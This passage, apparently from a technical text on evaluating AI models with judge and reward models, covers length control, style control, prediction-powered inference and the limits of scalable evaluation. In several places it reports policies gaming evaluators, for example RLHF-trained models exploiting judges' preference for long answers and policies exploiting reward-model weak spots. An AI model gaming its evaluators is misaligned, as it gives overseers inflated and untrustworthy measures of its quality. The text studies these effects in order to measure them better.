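A developer can also keep the evaluator and try to subtract its known biases. The best-studied of these is judge models' preference for long answers. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because people showed similar biases in the data analysed. Competition on the leaderboard then showed that a model could exploit the judge's preference for long answers much further than people's preference would have allowed.

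Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the evaluated model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers. The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much the judge rewards this model's extra length, and the tanh flattens out because each further paragraph matters less. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average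 the predictions over all 805 prompts.

Suppose the general advantage is −0.2, $\phi$ is 1, and the prompt term is zero. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the judge prefers it 64% of the time. Without the length term, the predicted rate is 45%, so the model is slightly worse than the baseline.

Correcting for length makes AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After correction, these win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the rankings, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

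Someone could game the regression by cutting all of a model's poor answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before correction and 25.9% after. To limit this, they added a weak penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute as much as it can to the model first. The corrected win rate for the manipulated answers then fell to 12.2%.

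The penalty can mislead when a policy always writes long answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. If a policy's answers are always far longer than the baseline's, the tanh term is close to 1 on every prompt. The regression then can't separate a reward for length from a real advantage, and the penalty pushes it towards attributing the effect to the model. Preference training often lengthens answers, so the correction may be least reliable for the policies that need it most. A developer could get the missing variation by asking the policy for some shorter answers.

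Arena's style control uses the same idea with human votes. It adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + w \cdot z\big)$$

where $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers and $w$ holds the weights that voters give to them. The scores $s$ then rank the models as if every answer had the same style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) included length and markdown, the markup that produces features such as headings and lists, and the ranking changed. LMSYS presented this as an answer to users who wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

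### Biases that nobody has named

In 2025, LMArena added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the features its style-controlled ranking adjusts for, because recent models had become more emotionally expressive. Until then, the ranking had counted any advantage from a cheerful tone as substance. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that their analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better. If so, the correction removes some quality along with the style.

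Correcting for length has the same difficulty, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. The Paris date is a harder case. A developer could add the number of dates in each answer to the regression, but the correction would discount a correct date as much as a false one. Someone would have to look up the date to tell them apart, and doing so gives better evidence than the regression can.

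Correcting one bias can make a judge less accurate. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is designed to look better. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel position bias, agreement fell to 45.6%, because position bias had masked part of the judges' length bias. Always choosing the shorter answer would have matched the human labels 79.9% of the time.

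The judges' internal activations contained better information than their verdicts. A small classifier that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on those activations matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of nine surface features. With shuffled labels, the figure was 50.7%. This is encouraging for building better judges, but the classifier learned from human labels, so it misses whatever the labelers missed. The researchers also note that they controlled only for the features they measured.

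The evidence for length control also depends on human preference votes. Dubois and colleagues report that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but they call Arena a silver standard and acknowledge that its voters may attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy. The improvement did not hold in Liu, Liu and Cohan's comparison of 23 mostly newer models, where AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking was 0.761 without length control and 0.746 with it. Length control is still worth using because it blocks a known way of cheating, but the corrected win rate still measures only the judge's preferences.

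### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

A developer can correct a judge model's overall result without identifying the judge's particular errors. The developer collects trusted labels, such as verdicts by experts who have looked everything up, for a small random sample of $n$ of the policy's answers. The judge assesses the same sample and many more answers. The developer then estimates the judge's average error from the sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall result.

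Suppose the judge approves 70% of all the policy's answers. In the sample that experts also grade, the judge approves 72% and the experts approve 60%. The judge's approval rate is 12 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 58%. This correction doesn't require knowing whether length, tone or false dates caused the error.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its general form the estimate is

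$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_N - \bar{j}_n)$$

where $\bar{s}_n$ is the experts' average on the sample, $\bar{j}_n$ is the judge's average on the same sample, and $\bar{j}_N$ is the judge's average on the large set. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. It was 1 in the example, and at 0 the developer ignores the judge. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average.

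The best weight depends on how well the judge follows the experts. With unlimited judge labels, $\bar{j}_N$ has no sampling error and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,j) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(j)\Big)$$

This variance is smallest at $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(s,j)/\mathrm{Var}(j)$, where it equals $\mathrm{Var}(s)(1-c^2)/n$, with $c$ the correlation between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. Using the judge therefore multiplies the variance by $1-c^2$. At $c = 0.7$ that factor is 0.51, so $n$ trusted labels give the same variance as about $2n$ would without the judge. The equivalent number is about $1.3n$ at $c = 0.5$ and $5.3n$ at $c = 0.9$.

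The estimate is only as independent as the trusted labels. If the labels come from raters who don't look up dates, the method corrects the judge towards human approval, and the 58% estimates approval, however narrow its margin of error. A panel of judge models does not remove the need for trusted labels, especially since the nine judges that Kohli tested provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

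### Why the correlation must come from the trained policy

A judge's correlation with the truth on old answers can be a poor guide to its correlation on new ones. In the shared-error model with all variances at 1, the reward model's score has a correlation of 0.71 with quality across the starting policy's answers, so using it would make each trusted label as useful as two without it. If the developer keeps only the best-scoring of 16 answers to each prompt, the remaining scores are all high and their variance falls to about 30% of the original, while much of the variation in quality remains. The correlation drops to about 0.48, and each trusted label is then only as useful as 1.3 without the score.

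An outdated correlation is a mild problem if the trusted labels come from the trained policy's answers. The estimate is still right on average but less precise than planned. An outdated measure of the judge's bias is much worse, as a simpler method of correction shows. If a judge approves a share $t$ of good answers and a share $f$ of bad ones, and a share $b$ of all answers are good, its approval rate is $a = tb + f(1-b)$. Rearranging gives

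$$b = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose half the answers are good both before and after training, and the judge always approves 80% of good answers. Its approval of bad answers rises from 30% before training to 48% afterwards, about the same rise as Wen and colleagues found among programmers. Its overall approval rate then rises from 55% to 64%. A developer who applies the old error rates to the new result would estimate that $(0.64 - 0.30)/0.50 = 68\%$ of the answers are now good. The correction therefore turns a 9-point rise in approval into an estimated 18-point improvement, when the true improvement is zero.

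*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into a more elaborate statistical estimate. The estimate can let those rates differ between groups of answers, which would help if the developer treated the trained policy's answers as a separate group. According to the paper, most existing pipelines either take the judge's output as the truth or try to stabilize it with rough fixes, such as repeating or rewording the prompt. Those fixes reduce noise but don't remove errors that the judge makes every time.

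### The limit when the judge is no better than the policy

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, ask how much any such method could save when new models may be better than every available judge. They first show why an uncorrected judge is dangerous in that case. Suppose a judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key. A new model that correctly answers every question the judge does, and some that the judge gets wrong, loses a point for each of those extra correct answers. If several new models are like this, the key ranks them in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

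Their main result concerns labels with two values, such as correct or incorrect. Let $b$ be the share of the policy's answers that are truly good, and let $A$ be how often the judge's label matches the true one. They prove that

$$0.5 \le A \le b \quad \text{implies} \quad c^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so each trusted label is worth at most two. A developer who needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference if it uses only the labels themselves and doesn't model how they depend on the prompts.

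The limit is hard to reach. If 80% of a policy's answers are good, and the judge is right about 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, then $c^2$ is about 0.26 and each trusted label is worth 1.36. The best possible judge with the same overall accuracy rejects every bad answer and a quarter of the good ones, which raises the value to 1.6.

The condition $A \le b$ compares the judge's performance with the policy's, which makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The condition often fails for win rates, because a policy may truly win only 55% of its comparisons while the judge is right about 70% of them. The theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, but the savings in trusted labels are still small. In an even contest where the judge errs equally often in both directions, $c = 2A - 1$, so the judge must be right about 85% of the time before each trusted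 label is worth two.

High agreement doesn't ensure any saving. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that approves a random 90% of them agrees with the truth 82% of the time and has no bias on average. But its correlation with the truth is zero, so it provides no saving.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbots' answers. The saving was below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It increased somewhat when judges gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor was then slightly above two for judging Llama 3 70B but still below two for judging the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

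The limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for instance when the judge can run a program's tests or compare a date with a reference work. The result also applies to people, so if crowdworkers' majority verdicts are less accurate than the policy, their labels add little to those of experts.

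### Two benchmarks and their gold standards

Frick and colleagues built the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations to find which measurements of a reward model predict how much people will like a policy trained with it. The benchmark contains 16,038 votes from Arena and 81,760 answers to questions with checkable solutions. They compared each reward model's results on these data with the Arena scores of the nine policies described earlier.

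A reward model's ability to rank other companies' models barely predicted how well a policy trained with it would perform. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked models on hard prompts almost as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but agreed with voters on only 56.6% of individual pairs. The policy trained with it did no better than the untrained model. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a rank correlation of 0.76 but agreed with voters on 62.1% of pairs, and its policy gained 26 points. Accuracy on individual pairs matters more because training uses the reward model to choose between single answers.

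A reward model's results on its weakest categories also predicted the policy's Arena score better than its average results did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy exploits any area where the reward model is weak during training. This explanation fits the experiments on overoptimization.

Preference Proxy Evaluations does not test the last step. Its best predictor is agreement with Arena votes, and the outcome is also Arena votes. The paper is good evidence about whether a training reward will raise human approval. The sets of checkable questions could be better evidence of quality, but the researchers also judged those measurements by how well they predicted votes. One result hints that the two kinds of measurement differ. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, agreement with votes predicted them slightly less well, while the measurements of correctness predicted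 them as well as before.

AlignEval, the benchmark from Liu, Liu and Cohan, ranks models indirectly, by how well they judge other models' answers. GPT-4o assessed 15 models both as answerers and as judges. On Arena-Hard prompts, the models whose answers GPT-4o preferred also tended to be the ones whose judgements matched its own. The rank correlation was 0.97 after the researchers discarded the 50.7% of cases in which GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and 0.79 with those cases included.

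The finished benchmark has 2,671 pairs of answers with stored labels, so testing a new model requires no judge. It comes in two versions, one with GPT-4o's labels and one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Their rankings of 23 models had correlations of 0.856 and 0.885 with Arena's style-controlled ranking. Averaging either ranking with IFEval's raised the correlation to 0.946, compared with 0.919 for IFEval alone.

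No judge reads the policy's answers in AlignEval, so longer answers don't help a policy, but it can still win by sharing the preferences of the model that supplied the labels. GPT-4o came second out of 23 with GPT-4o's labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with Claude's. If the labelling model overlooks false dates, a model that notices them will lose marks for disagreeing. Liu, Liu and Cohan also warn that a developer could raise a model's rank by training it as a judge, without improving its answers. They again used Arena as the gold standard, for lack of a better alternative, and acknowledged that it may be biased.

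### Who supplied the truth

Models often produce some of the labels that are treated as trusted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, tests judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. All the agents and judges in the study came from one model family. The paper lists both facts as limitations and recommends repeating one of its main tests with another family as the most valuable next step.

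The 15 expert scores could be used to correct the 39 model labels instead of just being used alongside them. The variance of the estimate would then be $1 - c^2/(1 + n/N)$ times the variance from the expert scores alone, where $c$ is the correlation between the model's labels and the experts' scores, $n$ is the number of expert scores, and $N$ is the number of answers that only the model has labelled. With so few model labels, even a correlation of 0.9 would make the estimate only about as precise as one from 36 expert scores, well short of the 54 answers labelled in total. The researchers would also need fresh expert scores to measure the correlation, because they had already used these 15 to calibrate the model.

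The same questions apply to a developer's claim that its new model is more honest or better aligned. If an earlier model from the same company wrote the test scenarios, labelled the correct behaviour and graded the results, all three steps may share errors with the model under test. Family preference alone averaged 6.7 points in the study by Awuni and colleagues. The developer's claim is much stronger if people outside the company have labelled a random sample of the new model's transcripts and the developer reports how often its grader disagreed with them. A few hundred such labels could show whether the grader scores the new model more leniently than the old one.

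### Validating an instrument without a standard

A sceptic could object that all of these checks still depend on human judgement. People write the unit tests, experts rely on reference works by other people, and somebody decides what counts as sycophancy. If raters need checking, so do the people who check them, and so on with no obvious end.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how physicists dealt with the same problem. Early thermometers contained mercury, alcohol or air, and instruments that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. The best fluid would be the one that expands evenly as the temperature rises, but to identify it, physicists already needed a thermometer they could trust.

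In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He varied something that should not affect the reading and checked whether the reading changed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air of different densities, so he preferred air. His test could rule out bad thermometers, but a thermometer that passed could still be wrong.

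Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. At first they trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Now they trust thermometers over their hands, because the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold.

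Checks on raters can work in the same way. An expert with a reference work agrees with ordinary raters that Lyon is the wrong answer, which is one reason to trust the expert, and then corrects them about the date. The raters and the expert both use human judgement, but they don't make the same errors. So the regress is harmless as long as each new check can catch mistakes that the previous one missed.

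Developers can also run a close equivalent of Regnault's test by rewriting answers in a neutral style, or changing their order, and seeing whether the evaluator's verdict changes. When Li and colleagues rewrote the students' answers, the leakage score fell by about half. As with thermometers, an evaluator can pass this test and still be wrong, because a judge that never checks dates will prefer the answer with the false date in any style.

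Unlike water measured with a thermometer, a policy in preference training changes in whatever way raises its score. So although Regnault could validate an air thermometer once and then use it for years, a developer has to validate raters and judges again after each round of training, using trusted labels for the new policy's answers.
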